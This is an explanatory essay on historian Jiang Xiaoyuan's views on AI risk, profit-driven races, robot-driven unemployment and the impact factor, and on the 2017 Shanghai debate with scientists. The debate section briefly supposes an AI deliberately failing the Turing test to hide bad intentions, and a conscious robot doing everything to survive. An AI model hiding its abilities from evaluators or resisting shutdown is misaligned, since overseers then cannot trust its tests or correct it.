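# Jiang Xiaoyuan on capital, commercial interests and the AI race

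## Jiang Xiaoyuan and the argument about profit

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science who believes that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity. In 2017 he was dean of the School of History and Culture of Science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and chaired Shanghai's society for the history of science and technology. It is unclear whether he still holds either post. He and his collaborator Mu Yunqiu have published a series of research papers in his university's journal, and he has presented the same material to general readers in magazines such as *Dushu*, a monthly of books and ideas. He also speaks at the Wenhui Lecture Hall, a public lecture series that the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) runs and reports on.

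According to *Wenhui Bao*'s record of a round table on 8 July 2017, *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017), Jiang argued that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and that AI might eventually destroy humanity. He concluded that society must prevent some technologies from being developed at all, instead of regulating them afterwards.

If AI is so dangerous, why don't the people who build it slow down voluntarily? One answer is that companies build AI because it is profitable, and a company that holds back for safety loses ground to one that does not. This answer fits Jiang's outlook, and parts of it appear in his public remarks. But no essay, interview or column has turned up in which he sets out a general thesis about AI and capital, meaning money invested for a return and the firms and investors who direct it. Such a text may exist, but for now the argument below is a reconstruction,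 and his own words support some parts of it much better than others.

### The argument in steps

1. Investors seek returns. Jiang has said as much about business in general. In *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* (2017) ("Jiang Xiaoyuan: we can no longer kneel to the impact factor!"), a lecture of 25 February that *Wenhui Bao* printed three days later, he remarked that commercial bodies pursue maximum profit, and he found nothing immoral in it. He was talking about a company that sold citation data, not about an AI firm.

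2. Returns, not needs, select what gets built. The support here is a fragment. At the July round table, which *Wenhui Bao* printed on 18 July 2017, Jiang objected to industrial robots that factories install purely to cut costs. That remark concerns the adoption of a machine that already exists, and it leaves open how investors choose which AI systems to fund.

3. Whoever stops loses to whoever continues. This is the logic of an AI race, a competition between firms or states in which each fears the cost of falling behind. Jiang conceded at the same round table that others would do the work if "we" did not, but he was replying to a scientist who had spoken of rival countries. He did not mention commercial pressure, the push on a firm to release or adopt a technology because delay costs it sales, funding or position.

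4. Appeals to conscience therefore fail. No text by Jiang has turned up that draws this conclusion from the profit motive. His call to stop some technologies at the source comes closest, since someone who trusted in voluntary restraint (slowing or stopping work without a law that compels it) would have less need of such a measure. He could distrust developers for other reasons, though, such as their curiosity or their belief that the danger is still far off.

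The first step is almost a truism. The second needs more defence than it usually gets, because people often pay for what they need, so companies can profit by meeting those needs. Profit and need diverge when a sale harms someone outside it, or when those in need cannot pay. For example, when a factory buys a robot to cut costs, the factory and the robot maker both gain, but the worker who loses a job had no part in the sale.

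The argument depends mostly on its third step, which does not require anyone to be greedy. A director who sincerely wants to slow down may still reason that a less careful rival will take the market, so stopping would cost the firm a great deal and make nobody safer. But the same reasoning applies without investors, since two state laboratories that sell nothing can be locked in the same race. This is a problem for an argument about profit. Jiang's recorded concession is about countries, so it supports the claim about rivalry but neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about capital.

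The last step follows only when one party holds back alone. A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for stopping, at least where it is enforced. So even if all four steps are sound, they support laws or agreements between states and do not show that nothing can be done.

Other Chinese scholars have openly stated what is missing from Jiang's argument. Liu Haijun (刘海军), a professor of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, reads AI through Marx's *Capital* in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (2021). He argues that under capitalism the instruments of labour serve capital's pursuit of profit, so AI becomes a means of competition and people end up in servitude to things. This states the second step in full and much of the third. Liu credits AI with raising productivity and freeing people's time. He blames private ownership, not the technology itself, for turning those gains into unemployment and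 inequality, and expects socialist public ownership to resolve the conflict.

Jiang could not easily accept that remedy. If the danger lay in who owns AI, changing the owner would remove it, and there would be no reason to keep any technology from developing. His proposal to hold some technologies back makes sense only if they are dangerous whoever owns them. The pursuit of profit can therefore explain why a dangerous technology keeps advancing, but it can't be his reason for thinking the technology dangerous.

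Work by Wang Yanyu (王彦雨, 2020), a historian of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, supports the fourth step. In *人工智能风险研究*, he argues that existing ways of governing AI risk will largely fail to contain it, and among his reasons are the failures of ethical constraints and companies' self-regulation. Another is the belief that innovation should have no forbidden zones. That belief is more a scientific ideal than a commercial one, so Wang, like Jiang in his round-table remarks, allows for causes other than money.

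### The lecture on *Nature*

Jiang's most detailed account of commerce in science concerns the British weekly journal *Nature*. He and Mu were studying the science fiction it prints when they came across articles there promoting the impact factor, a score that ranks journals by how often other authors cite them. They worked on the subject for about five years, and Jiang presented the results in his February 2017 lecture. He asked how *Nature* had acquired what he called a mythical standing in China. A decade earlier, he said, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities could receive a bonus of 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for publishing one paper in it.

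Part of his answer is marketing. In the 1990s *Nature* courted Chinese scientists with copies of the magazine and regular e-mails of abstracts in Chinese. The other part is its impact factor. By Jiang's figures for 2016, *Nature* ranked ninth among the 8,778 journals in the Science Citation Index, with an impact factor of 38, while the highest-scoring English-language journal published in China reached 14. Most of the top twenty were specialist journals, so admirers of *Nature*, which covers all the sciences, could take ninth place as proof that it was the world's leading journal.

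Jiang then turned to the company behind the score, the Institute for Scientific Information. It was a private American firm, though many Chinese readers took it for an international public body. Its founder, Eugene Garfield, gave it that name in 1960. As Jiang tells it, Garfield himself said the name would lead people, especially in developing countries, to assume the institute was state-run and non-profit. Garfield sold a fifth of the firm to Wall Street venture investors in 1964, the year the citation index first appeared. The journal rankings followed in 1975. He sold a majority stake in 1988, and the business changed owners again in 1992 and 2016.

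The core of the lecture is the arithmetic. A journal's impact factor for a given year is

citations in that year to everything the journal published in the previous two years ÷ the number of "citable items" it published in those two years.

The numerator of the impact factor counts citations to every piece a journal prints, including news stories and comments, but the denominator counts only the citable items, which are roughly the research papers. Jiang said that three of *Nature*'s eighteen sections counted as citable, and that research papers often made up only about a tenth of the pieces in mixed journals like it. If a journal prints 1,000 pieces in two years, 100 of them research papers, and the 1,000 pieces are cited 3,000 times in the following year, its impact factor is 30. It would be 3 if the denominator included every piece.

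An editor who wants a higher score therefore has a reason to print fewer research papers, and Jiang's counts suggest that editors did so. He found that *Nature* had halved its number of research papers since 1975, and that *The Lancet*, a medical weekly, had cut its number to between a quarter and a fifth of what it once was. *The Lancet* went from 821 in 2000 to 271 in 2014. Jiang does not mention in the lecture that cutting a paper also removes its citations. In the example above, dropping a paper raises the score only if that paper would have drawn fewer than 30 citations. Editors have to cut the papers that would draw relatively few citations, which fits Jiang's observation that journals can favour much-cited authors and subjects.

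Journals could also negotiate how many citable items the company counted when calculating their scores. After *The Lancet*'s score dropped in 1999, its editors complained that the company had counted too many items, and the company revised the number. Another medical journal calculated its own score as 11, while the company calculated it as 3, and they settled on 8. The company declined to publish how it selected citable items.

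Jiang's harshest charge is that the firm and *Nature* tacitly colluded from 1975. His evidence is that *Nature* and *Science*, its American counterpart, printed Garfield's advocacy but not the objections to it, and that their low rankings rose sharply after Garfield altered the formula. This shows that both sides gained, but not that they had an understanding, since each could have followed its own interest without one. Jiang has better support for his point that *Nature* has no editorial board, which its editor Philip Campbell confirmed with some pride in a 2014 interview. Staff editors decide what appears. The printed lecture also includes a subheading that wrongly denies that *Nature* uses anonymous review at all. The journal sends papers to anonymous outside referees, although its editors have the final say.

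Jiang also argued that the score would have had little power in China if universities had not wanted it. In his account, eminent scholars once made appointments on their own authority and answered for the results. The committees that replaced them needed a measure that looked objective, and a foreign score let them make appointments without anyone being responsible for the outcome. Chinese scientists then sent their best work to foreign journals and paid page charges, which Jiang put at several billion yuan a year, while Chinese libraries paid for access to the same work. He blamed his compatriots for mistaking a commercial product for a public institution of science, and did not fault Garfield for making money.

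Jiang did not mention AI in the lecture, so any bearing it has on AI is an inference. It does give an example of the second step. Once a ranking brought in money and prestige, it changed what journals printed, and nobody had to break a rule. A journal that kept all its research papers while its competitors cut theirs would have risked falling in the ranking, which is the third step on a small scale. The case cannot show that AI developers behave in the same way. The stakes also differ greatly, since a bad measure of journals wastes public money and distorts careers but does not threaten anyone's life. Universities and research academies also did as much as any investor to keep the system going.

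The lecture seems to conflict with the fourth step of the reconstruction. Jiang acknowledged that some developing countries had tried to resist the impact factor and failed, but he still told his audience that such countries should and must resist it. He proposed that China build its own, more open system for judging journals, even if the result was bound to be a compromise.

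## Factory robots: profit or need

At the Shanghai round table in July 2017, the moderator asked Jiang to assess AI in China. According to *Wenhui Bao*'s record, he replied that China led the world in using factory robots but should also expect large numbers of workers to lose their jobs. He warned that continuing to encourage robots before society was prepared would cause trouble later. He said a robot was worth considering if it upgraded production technology, but if it only lowered costs, local governments should not encourage it or adopt policies to promote it, because the losses may outweigh the gains.

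This request is modest because Jiang did not propose a ban, and any factory could still buy any robot with its own money. He was addressing officials, so his advice does not change the commercial pressure on factories to keep up with rivals that have robots.

His distinction is also hard to apply. A welding robot may make more even seams and also replace three welders. One possible test is whether the factory's owner would still want the robot if it saved nothing on wages, but Jiang offered no test of this kind.

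### The worker's next job

Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends largely on what the displaced worker does next. In a hypothetical example that is not Jiang's, a robot that costs 70,000 yuan a year replaces a worker who earns 100,000. The firm gains 30,000 yuan a year, and the worker looks for another job.

| Yearly pay in the next job | Firm | Worker | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | +30,000 | 0 | +30,000 |
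| 80,000 | +30,000 | −20,000 | +10,000 |
| 70,000 | +30,000 | −30,000 | 0 |
| 60,000 | +30,000 | −40,000 | −10,000 |
| no job | +30,000 | −100,000 | −70,000 |

The table assumes that the robot produces exactly as much as the worker did, that the firm's prices stay the same, and that pay equals the value of what a worker produces. The old wage cancels out of the total. The firm gains the old wage minus the cost of the robot, and the worker loses the old wage minus the new one, which leaves

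joint gain = new wage − cost of the robot.

The firm compares the robot's cost with the wage it pays now, but the joint result for the firm and the worker depends on the wage the worker can get next. The two comparisons agree where people easily find equally good work, but they can differ in a town with a single large factory, even though the machine and the firm's saving are the same. Retraining can raise the worker's next wage, which gives some concrete meaning to Jiang's remark about preparing society first. If the worker spends a year without a job and then earns 80,000, the firm and the worker together lose 70,000 in the first year and need seven more years to make it up.

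Relaxing the assumptions sometimes strengthens the case for the robot. If it makes better goods, or more of them, the joint gain grows, and Jiang was willing to consider this kind of robot. If the firm lowers its prices, customers receive part of the firm's 30,000, and the factory may sell enough extra goods to hire again. But the calculation leaves out what a job gives people besides pay.

Jiang's case is stronger on public encouragement, the point he actually raised. Suppose the robot costs 110,000 and the city contributes 20,000. The firm pays 90,000, which is 10,000 less than the worker's wage. But the city is 20,000 poorer, so firm and city together lose 10,000, even if the worker immediately finds an equally good job. A subsidy is unnecessary if the robot would save money without it, and wasteful otherwise, unless the robot brings some wider benefit, such as know-how that other factories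 can copy. That kind of benefit is close to what Jiang meant by upgrading.

### Are the new jobs among the 90 per cent?

Jiang said that AI experts typically answer fears about unemployment by saying that a new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. The China Development Research Foundation (中国发展研究基金会, 2018) made a typical version of this argument in a report that the investment fund Sequoia China supported. It expected AI to replace or disrupt millions of jobs and to create millions of others. But it added that if workers could not acquire the skills for the new jobs, the country might face too little employment and a worse distribution of income.

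Jiang replied that the same experts say AI will be able to take over more than 90% of jobs, and he asked whether that 90% includes the new jobs.

This shows a contradiction only if the 90% covers future jobs as well as present ones. If it covers only today's jobs, we can infer little from it about jobs that nobody has invented yet. Someone in 1800 could have correctly predicted that machines would take over most farm work without knowing anything about electricians.

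The question is more forceful if one asks why AI can do so many jobs. If it can do them only because they are routine, it may not be able to do new ones. But if it can do them because it reads, reasons and talks much as people do, then any new job that needs the same abilities is at risk from the day it appears. Jiang did not say this, but his question depends on it. If machines took 90 out of 100 jobs and could also do nine in ten of the new ones, the economy would have to create 900 new jobs to bring human employment back to 100.

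In *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* ("AI has arrived; can communism be far behind?"), the Fudan University economist Kou Zonglai (寇宗来, 2018) described a process that could produce this result. He expects machines to replace people in every kind of mass production. People would keep the work that AI cannot do and work for markets too small to be worth automating. New jobs might keep appearing, but machines would take over any that grew into a mass occupation. Kou admitted that much of this was guesswork and told readers they could treat it as science fiction.

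Jiang did not say who gave the 90% figure, and the forecasts that Liu collected in 2021 are mostly much lower. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University ranked 702 occupations by their risk of automation and estimated that 47% of American jobs, 35% of British jobs and 49% of Japanese jobs were at risk. The consultancy PwC expected AI to replace 38% of American jobs by 2030. A Chinese estimate is that AI will affect 76.76% of the country's workers within twenty years, though not necessarily replace them. The 90% figure appears in a 2017 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang, but it applies only to certain occupations, such as translators, drivers, accountants and security guards. They predicted that AI would affect about half of all work within ten years, so Jiang overstated their forecast if it was his source.

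All these figures describe what machines might be able to do. A firm replaces a worker with a machine only if the machine is also cheaper, so even if the 90% figure is correct, it is an upper limit on how much replacement would happen.

The best evidence for the experts' answer is historical. In *A New Industrial Revolution*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) writes that two hundred years of technological change have not raised unemployment. If machines simply used up jobs, hardly anyone would be working by now. Kishtainy adds that this broad pattern hides complications. Jiang's question in effect challenges the pattern, because earlier machines could not do most of the new jobs they led to. Liu raises the same doubt. Displaced workers once moved from farms to factories and then to services, and he asks where they can go when AI enters both factories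 and services. He thinks some people in mid-level jobs could move down to less skilled work, but very few could move up into creative work.

### More robots than ever

Chinese policy has gone against Jiang's advice. The State Council's national plan for AI is dated 8 July 2017, the day of the round table. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's own association, reported in *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, and had 2,027,000 at work, twice as many as three years before.

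Chinese factories installed another 354,000 robots in 2025, up 20%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was 59% of the world total. Worldwide installations grew 11% to more than 600,000, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China therefore accounts for roughly all of the year's increase. Electronics factories took 96,400 of the robots installed in China, car makers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700.

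The federation's president credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a new five-year plan that puts robotics at the center of Chinese industry. This complicates the idea that profit drives factories to adopt robots. Factories buy them to make money, but the government also wants them to, and Jiang objected to government encouragement.

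Robot counts do not show how many jobs were lost, or which robots upgraded production and which only cut costs. Many industrial robots also repeat programmed movements and involve little AI. The effect on workers depends on whether Chinese factories are short of labour, and informed people disagree about that. The federation expects labour shortages caused by an ageing population to keep demand for robots growing. If a robot fills a post that nobody would take, nobody loses a job and Jiang's objection no longer applies. But Xu Chenggang (许成钢, 2026), an economist at a Stanford University centre on China's economy, says in the interview *中国与民主资本主义体系* that China suffers from mass unemployment and surplus labour. In that case, many displaced workers would end up in the lower rows of the table. Both accounts could be true if young people avoid factory work and cannot find office work either.

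The benefits of robots are easier to document than their harm to workers. Liu cites a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels that followed industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised productivity and added about 0.37 percentage points to economic growth. Two Chinese economists, Chen Yongwei and Zeng Zhaorui, compared provinces over time and found higher productivity where factories used more robots. These results concern output, and testing Jiang's warning would require comparing the later jobs and pay of workers in places that automated quickly with those of similar workers elsewhere. The job losses in Liu's survey are mostly forecasts. Xu reports that most American companies no longer need junior programmers because AI can do their work, but he gives no figures.

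### The owner or the machine

Many critics of technology companies would accept Jiang's worry about cost-cutting but reject his wider view that AI is dangerous in itself. Yuan Wei (袁伟, 2021), who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial intelligence: to rule or serve humanity?") that AI's benefits and risks come from how people use it, which depends on who owns it and what a society values. Like Liu, he blames capitalism for unemployment and expects socialism to end it. The same machines would then give the workers they displace free time instead of leaving them unemployed.

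Yuan concludes that China, as a socialist country, has fundamentally removed the major risks and should seize the chance to develop AI. But Jiang was warning about China, and he feared mass unemployment under its existing system. Evidence could settle their disagreement. If Yuan is right, a Chinese worker who loses a job to a robot should have more leisure and no less security.

Yuan also denies that AI could ever rule or destroy humanity, because he thinks machines lack purposes, creativity and awareness of what they are doing. This argument does not depend on ownership. Its claim about creativity has become harder to defend, and it is also incomplete, since a machine can do great damage without having any purpose of its own.

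Liu goes further and says that AI and nuclear weapons threaten human existence only under capitalist private ownership. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for this claim because it had no private investors, yet, as Xu recalls, it competed in nuclear weapons and rockets whatever the cost. This favours Jiang's view of the technology over Liu's.

In a newer Marxist account, *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2025) pays more attention to competition. He writes that American capital and an early technical lead long determined the direction of AI. He thinks DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives its models away, has cast doubt on both the American monopoly and the profits investors expected from it. Xu sees free models as a commercial weakness, because they earn nothing and bring in less user data.

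Critics outside the Marxist tradition also focus on the companies. The sociologist Guobin Yang calls AI "first and foremost a money-making, resource-extractive industry" that receives heavy public subsidies. But in *AI Systems as a Mirror to Reaffirm the Significance of Human Storytelling*, Yang (2026) is concerned that such systems train people to think and feel as powerful institutions would like. Joseph Jones, a media scholar at West Virginia University, states his position in the title of his Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*. His main example is Facebook, which used AI to keep people on the site longer to meet its revenue goals, and so spread material that made them angry. This is a clearer case of profit diverging from need than a robot that works as advertised, because Facebook made money from a product that harmed its users.

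One of Jiang's two arguments about jobs concerns how robots are used, and the other concerns what they can do. He objects to factories buying robots to cut costs, but would consider the same robots if they were bought to improve production. Yuan and Liu could agree with much of that. The question about the 90% concerns what the machine can do, so it would remain whoever owned the machine. Public ownership might share out the income from automated work, but it would not create jobs.

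### Xu Chenggang's case for profit

Xu thinks profit makes technological progress possible. Caixin, a Chinese business news organisation, published a short English version of his argument in November 2018. In *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI*, Xu (2018) writes that all technological revolutions came from the market and from entrepreneurs acting on their own initiative, and that planners can only follow what others have already done. He reasons that nobody knows in advance which inventions will succeed, so a society needs many investors who risk their own money and lose it when they are wrong.

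As history, "all" is too strong. At the round table where Jiang spoke, the neuroscientist Lin Longnian mentioned that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had funded early work on the internet and satellite navigation. In *AI Is Part of Larger Technological Revolution*, the economist Carlota Perez (2024) dates a great leap in information technology to the 1990s, when the American government handed the internet over to the private sector. Companies spread the technology after the state had financed its early development. *未来产业的形成与发展*, a Chinese article on future industries, is more moderate than Xu. It agrees that governments do not create such industries by planning, but it accepts policies that create good conditions for them, and it names demand as the main constraint on AI's growth.

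Xu agrees that profit, rather than need, determines what gets built. In the 2026 interview he says that nothing in the capitalist world gets developed unless it can make money, but he regards this as a strength.

Xu also concedes much of what Jiang said about robots. In the longer Chinese text of his 2018 article, *人工智能、工业革命与制度*, he says that the aim of an automated company, which is profit, is essentially different from the aim of a national economy, which is the welfare of its people. He warns that automation may reduce welfare and cause social conflict unless the unemployed receive compensation, and he endorses in principle Bill Gates's idea of taxing robots to pay for it.

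Xu and Jiang disagree about compensation. Xu argues that industrial revolutions generate so much money that the winners can afford to pay the losers. When steam ferries replaced the boatmen on the Thames, he says, the new companies agreed to pay the men their former earnings every year. In the robot example, a firm that gains 30,000 can cover a worker's loss of 20,000 and keep 10,000, but it cannot cover a loss of 40,000. The firm's gain can fully compensate the worker only if the worker's next job pays at least as much as the robot costs.

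The Thames companies could afford to compensate the boatmen generously because steam ferries were faster, carried many more passengers and were cheaper to run. They had upgraded the technology, which is the case Jiang was willing to consider. They also had a reason to pay, since the boatmen could not vote but had legal rights and could cause trouble.

Xu doubts that China can manage this. He says that its AI investment comes mainly from the government, for strategic reasons, and loses money, so there would be no profits to help the unemployed. He thought it most likely that China would avoid large-scale automation for fear of unemployment. The robot figures for 2025 suggest that it is not doing so, at least in factories, although Xu was talking about AI as a whole.

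## The 2017 Shanghai debate: would scientists stop?

Jiang addressed his advice on robots to local officials. Later in the same discussion, he asked two scientists, Wei Hui (危辉) and Lin Longnian (林龙年), why they were building something they admitted was dangerous. Wei, a computer scientist at Fudan University, had just lectured on the state of AI. Lin studies the brain at East China Normal University. Yu Hai (于海), a Fudan sociologist, moderated, and *Wenhui Bao* billed the event as Jiang and Yu against the scientists.

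### "If we don't, others will"

The argument began when Jiang predicted that mass unemployment could end with AI destroying humanity. According to *Wenhui Bao*'s record, Lin replied that this was not certain. He said that either humans would wipe out AIs or AIs would wipe out humans, with a 50% chance of each. Jiang asked why anyone would build them, then. He thought AI's harms were outgrowing its benefits, and at this point he called for stopping some technologies at the source.

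Lin replied that if China gave up AI, American and British scientists would continue, and China would be as defenceless as it was a century ago, or would perish. He also argued from his own field that brain researchers kill animals, which would apparently be wrong by Jiang's reasoning, but what they learn can save patients.

Lin's 50% was probably a quip, but taking it literally helps to test his argument. Suppose that advanced AI carries a 50% risk for everyone, whether one country builds it or several do.

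| | Others continue | Others stop |
|---|---|---|
| China continues | 50% risk of extinction, China keeps up | 50% risk of extinction, China leads |
| China stops | 50% risk of extinction, China falls behind | no risk, nobody leads |

Lin is right if the others continue, because China would lose its position by stopping and protect nobody. But if the others stop, China should too, since no lead is worth an even chance of extinction. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to stop as long as it can trust the other to do the same. If the risk were tiny and the lead valuable, each side would rather continue whatever the other did, and an agreement would need penalties to hold. Lin's own figure for the risk is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement, though he did not mention one.

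At the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, a group of scientists called on governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. An article from CISS (2025), Tsinghua University's centre for international security and strategy, says that experts and officials from rival countries usually agree on the danger and sign declarations, but the competition resumes as soon as the panels end. Players in an assurance game would behave this way if they agreed about the danger but did not trust each other. The stakes have also risen since 2017. Wang Xingfu writes that AI became a key bargaining chip in geopolitics after DeepSeek's success.

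### Einstein and the bomb

Jiang conceded Lin's point that others would do the work if China did not. He compared AI to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was working on such a weapon, which helped start the American project. Near the end of his life, Einstein signed a manifesto against nuclear weapons. As Jiang reads it, Einstein had come to see the work as evil in itself, something he had supported only because he had no choice.

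This account simplifies the history a little. Einstein did not work on the bomb, and the 1955 manifesto, which Bertrand Russell drafted, asked governments to give up war altogether. More important for Lin's argument, the history shows that a race can start from a mistaken belief about a rival. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said that he would not have acted had he known this.

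The physicist Joseph Rotblat did stop, leaving the American bomb project in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up its own. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, although fear of a German bomb had brought many of them there. Their decision to stay supports Jiang's pessimism about scientists better than Einstein's change of mind does.

Jiang then mentioned his new book, *今天让科学做什么* ("What should we let science do today?"), which sorts science and technology into four types. He named two of them on stage: controversial work that is unnecessary, and controversial work that people now have no choice but to do. He put AI in the second. The labels suggest but don't confirm that the other two cover uncontroversial work. He added that Americans were keenest on military AI, and that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme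 that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

This is hard to reconcile with stopping technologies at the source. Perhaps Jiang wanted to stop only unnecessary work, but he made the proposal while arguing about AI, and exempting AI would leave out the technology he was warning about. Or he may have meant to exempt only military AI, which would fit his examples, though military and civilian systems rely on much of the same research. The word "now" allows a better reading, that a country may have to build AI while its rivals do, but should help to end the work everywhere once they are willing. This reading is consistent and matches the table above.

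It still gives up the idea of stopping at the source, because once several countries have built a technology, they can only restrain it afterwards. Jiang rejected that approach. Liu Yidong (刘益东, 2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* that all the existing defences against dangerous technology have serious gaps. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so restraint has held in that respect. But people decide whether to launch a nuclear missile, whereas Jiang feared that AI itself might destroy humanity. In that case, there may be no time for second thoughts like Einstein's.

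### The tiger cub

Jiang next called himself a technological pessimist. Wei had noted on a slide that no one can be convicted when a driverless car causes an accident, and Jiang asked him what he could do about such harms. Wei said that researchers still understood them poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that. Wei admitted that there was one and gave an example.

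A driverless car has to determine whether a traffic light is red. Its camera can misread the light because streets are full of other red and green things. An engineer could instead give every junction an internet address, so that the car could find its position by satellite and look up the light online. This is perfect in theory, Wei said, but anyone who hacked the site could change the signal and cause a crash. The engineer would try it anyway, because nobody had tried it before.

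Jiang had long used a common Chinese saying to compare AI to raising a tiger that will one day turn on its keeper. He said people tell themselves that the tiger is still small and far from eating anyone. He asked Wei whether it would not be more reasonable to think about the danger before deciding whether to raise it. Wei replied that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether something can be done and how hard it is.

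Wei had some reason to think the tiger was small. In his lecture, which *Wenhui Bao* (2017) printed the day after the round table, he reviewed decades of failed forecasts about AI. A Chinese program had just scored 105 out of 150 in the mathematics paper of the university entrance exam, losing marks because it could not handle questions in ordinary language. He said a computer would break down if someone asked it in words how many chickens and rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. Any good chatbot can now answer this. At the round table he also predicted that deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, would fail within a few years as a route to brain-like computing. Deep learning has produced today's most capable AI systems, though it may not resemble the brain.

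Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made a similar misjudgement by his own account. After he left Google in 2023, *Wenhui Bao* (2023) reported him as saying that he had once thought the danger remote but now found it serious and quite near. He still described stopping AI, Jiang's remedy, as naive.

Jiang's comparison makes the decision look easier than it is, because everyone knows what a tiger cub grows into. In the same article, Liang Zheng (梁正), who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, but acting afterwards is often too late or too expensive. Jiang's rule would sometimes stop technologies that would have turned out harmless, and Wei's would sometimes allow a dangerous one to develop.

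Liang thinks people have usually escaped the dilemma by adjusting as they went. Cars had brakes before they sold in large numbers, and makers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century after the car was invented. This works when early accidents are small enough to learn from, so it may be enough for driverless cars. It doesn't answer the fear that AI could destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Liang conceded that AI is developing much faster than earlier technologies did.

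### Who is to blame

Yu asked whether scientists should weigh the consequences of their work or put truth above everything. Lin replied that the people who use science do the harm, not scientists. He said fear of science would neither help the nation survive nor stop society from developing.

Chinese writers had argued about this before. In 2010 Zhang Kaixun wrote that science and technology are tools that bear no responsibility, so even calling them a double-edged sword misplaces the blame. Liu Huajie (刘华杰, 2010), a philosopher at Peking University, objected in *科学不是人* ("Science is not a person") that science is too bound up with people to be separated from them. Marxists such as Yuan Wei blame the economic system instead.

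Lin's answer works well enough for a stabbing, where the knife maker is innocent. In Wei's traffic-light example, the hacker is guilty, but the designer also chose a system that a single hacker could turn against every car at a junction. Some harms might involve no user. Lin told a listener that a conscious robot with the goal of preserving its own body would do everything it could to survive. If such a robot hurt someone, only the people who made it and gave it that goal could be responsible.

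The historian Yuval Noah Harari has criticised appeals to inevitability like Lin's. In an interview with the editor of *The Economist*, which the Chinese site DoNews wrote up as *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026), he says that the people driving the AI revolution lighten their own responsibility when they call its outcome inevitable. His suspicion is fair, but their claim could still be true even though it is convenient for them.

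A reporter asked Lin why he expected the good to outweigh the harm. Lin said that humanity had survived its weapons of mass destruction, and that environmental changes, not any species, had caused earlier extinctions. The second claim is wrong, because people hunted the great auk and the passenger pigeon to extinction. Jiang fears that a more capable machine could do something similar to us.

Another listener asked about science and philosophy. Lin said that philosophy gives way wherever scientists can test a claim by experiment, and Jiang disagreed, citing Stephen Hawking's late return to philosophical questions. Lin's standard is hard to apply to whether an advanced AI would destroy humanity, because the decisive experiment is to build one.

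### A limit at consciousness

Wei thought research should have some limits. When Yu mentioned the ethical restrictions on cloning, Wei said that cloning law had set a good example and that AI might need something similar. He said researchers were simulating calculation, reasoning and memory, and might have to slow down or stop if they got as far as simulating consciousness.

He took his examples from two films. In *I, Robot*, as he retold it, a company wants to destroy the only robot that has become self-aware, and the heroes try to save it. In *A.I.*, a robot boy outlives the parents he loves and sinks himself in the sea. The conscious machine is the victim in both stories, but Jiang was worried about people. Wei's limit would do little to protect them, since a car can crash and a factory robot can replace a worker without being conscious.

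Jiang pointed out that any such limit would be hard to enforce. To avoid alarming people, an AI with bad intentions might deliberately fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Wei's own remarks to a listener raised another difficulty. He said that consciousness emerges from a system as a whole, and that science may be unable to explain it by taking the system apart. If so, researchers could cross the line without intending to or noticing.

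The problem has already arisen. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* includes him among the experts whose views carry most weight with the Chinese public. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he says that human consciousness in the narrow sense has not appeared in machines, but that AI already behaves as if it were conscious. If the law went by behaviour, developers would already be in breach, but nobody would know how to check for inner experience instead.

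Lin did not want the limit anyway. He immediately said that conscious robots would be a very important research direction and that every country would surely invest heavily in them.

Cloning is much easier to regulate. The law can ban a clearly defined act, implanting a cloned embryo, and cloning offers little profit and no military advantage. The neurobiologist Rao Yi (饶毅, 2019) makes a related point in *基因编辑带来什么危机？*, arguing that there is little medical need to edit genes that children will pass on, because most families at risk can use screening instead. Rao called for a legal ban a year after the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins in breach of the existing rules. Those rules threatened few profits, but they still did not prevent the first violation. China did not make it a crime to implant cloned or gene-edited human embryos until 2021.

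Researchers' attitudes may also differ. Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) contrasts leading biologists' caution with AI developers' haste. Not all biologists are so cautious, as the case of He Jiankui shows.

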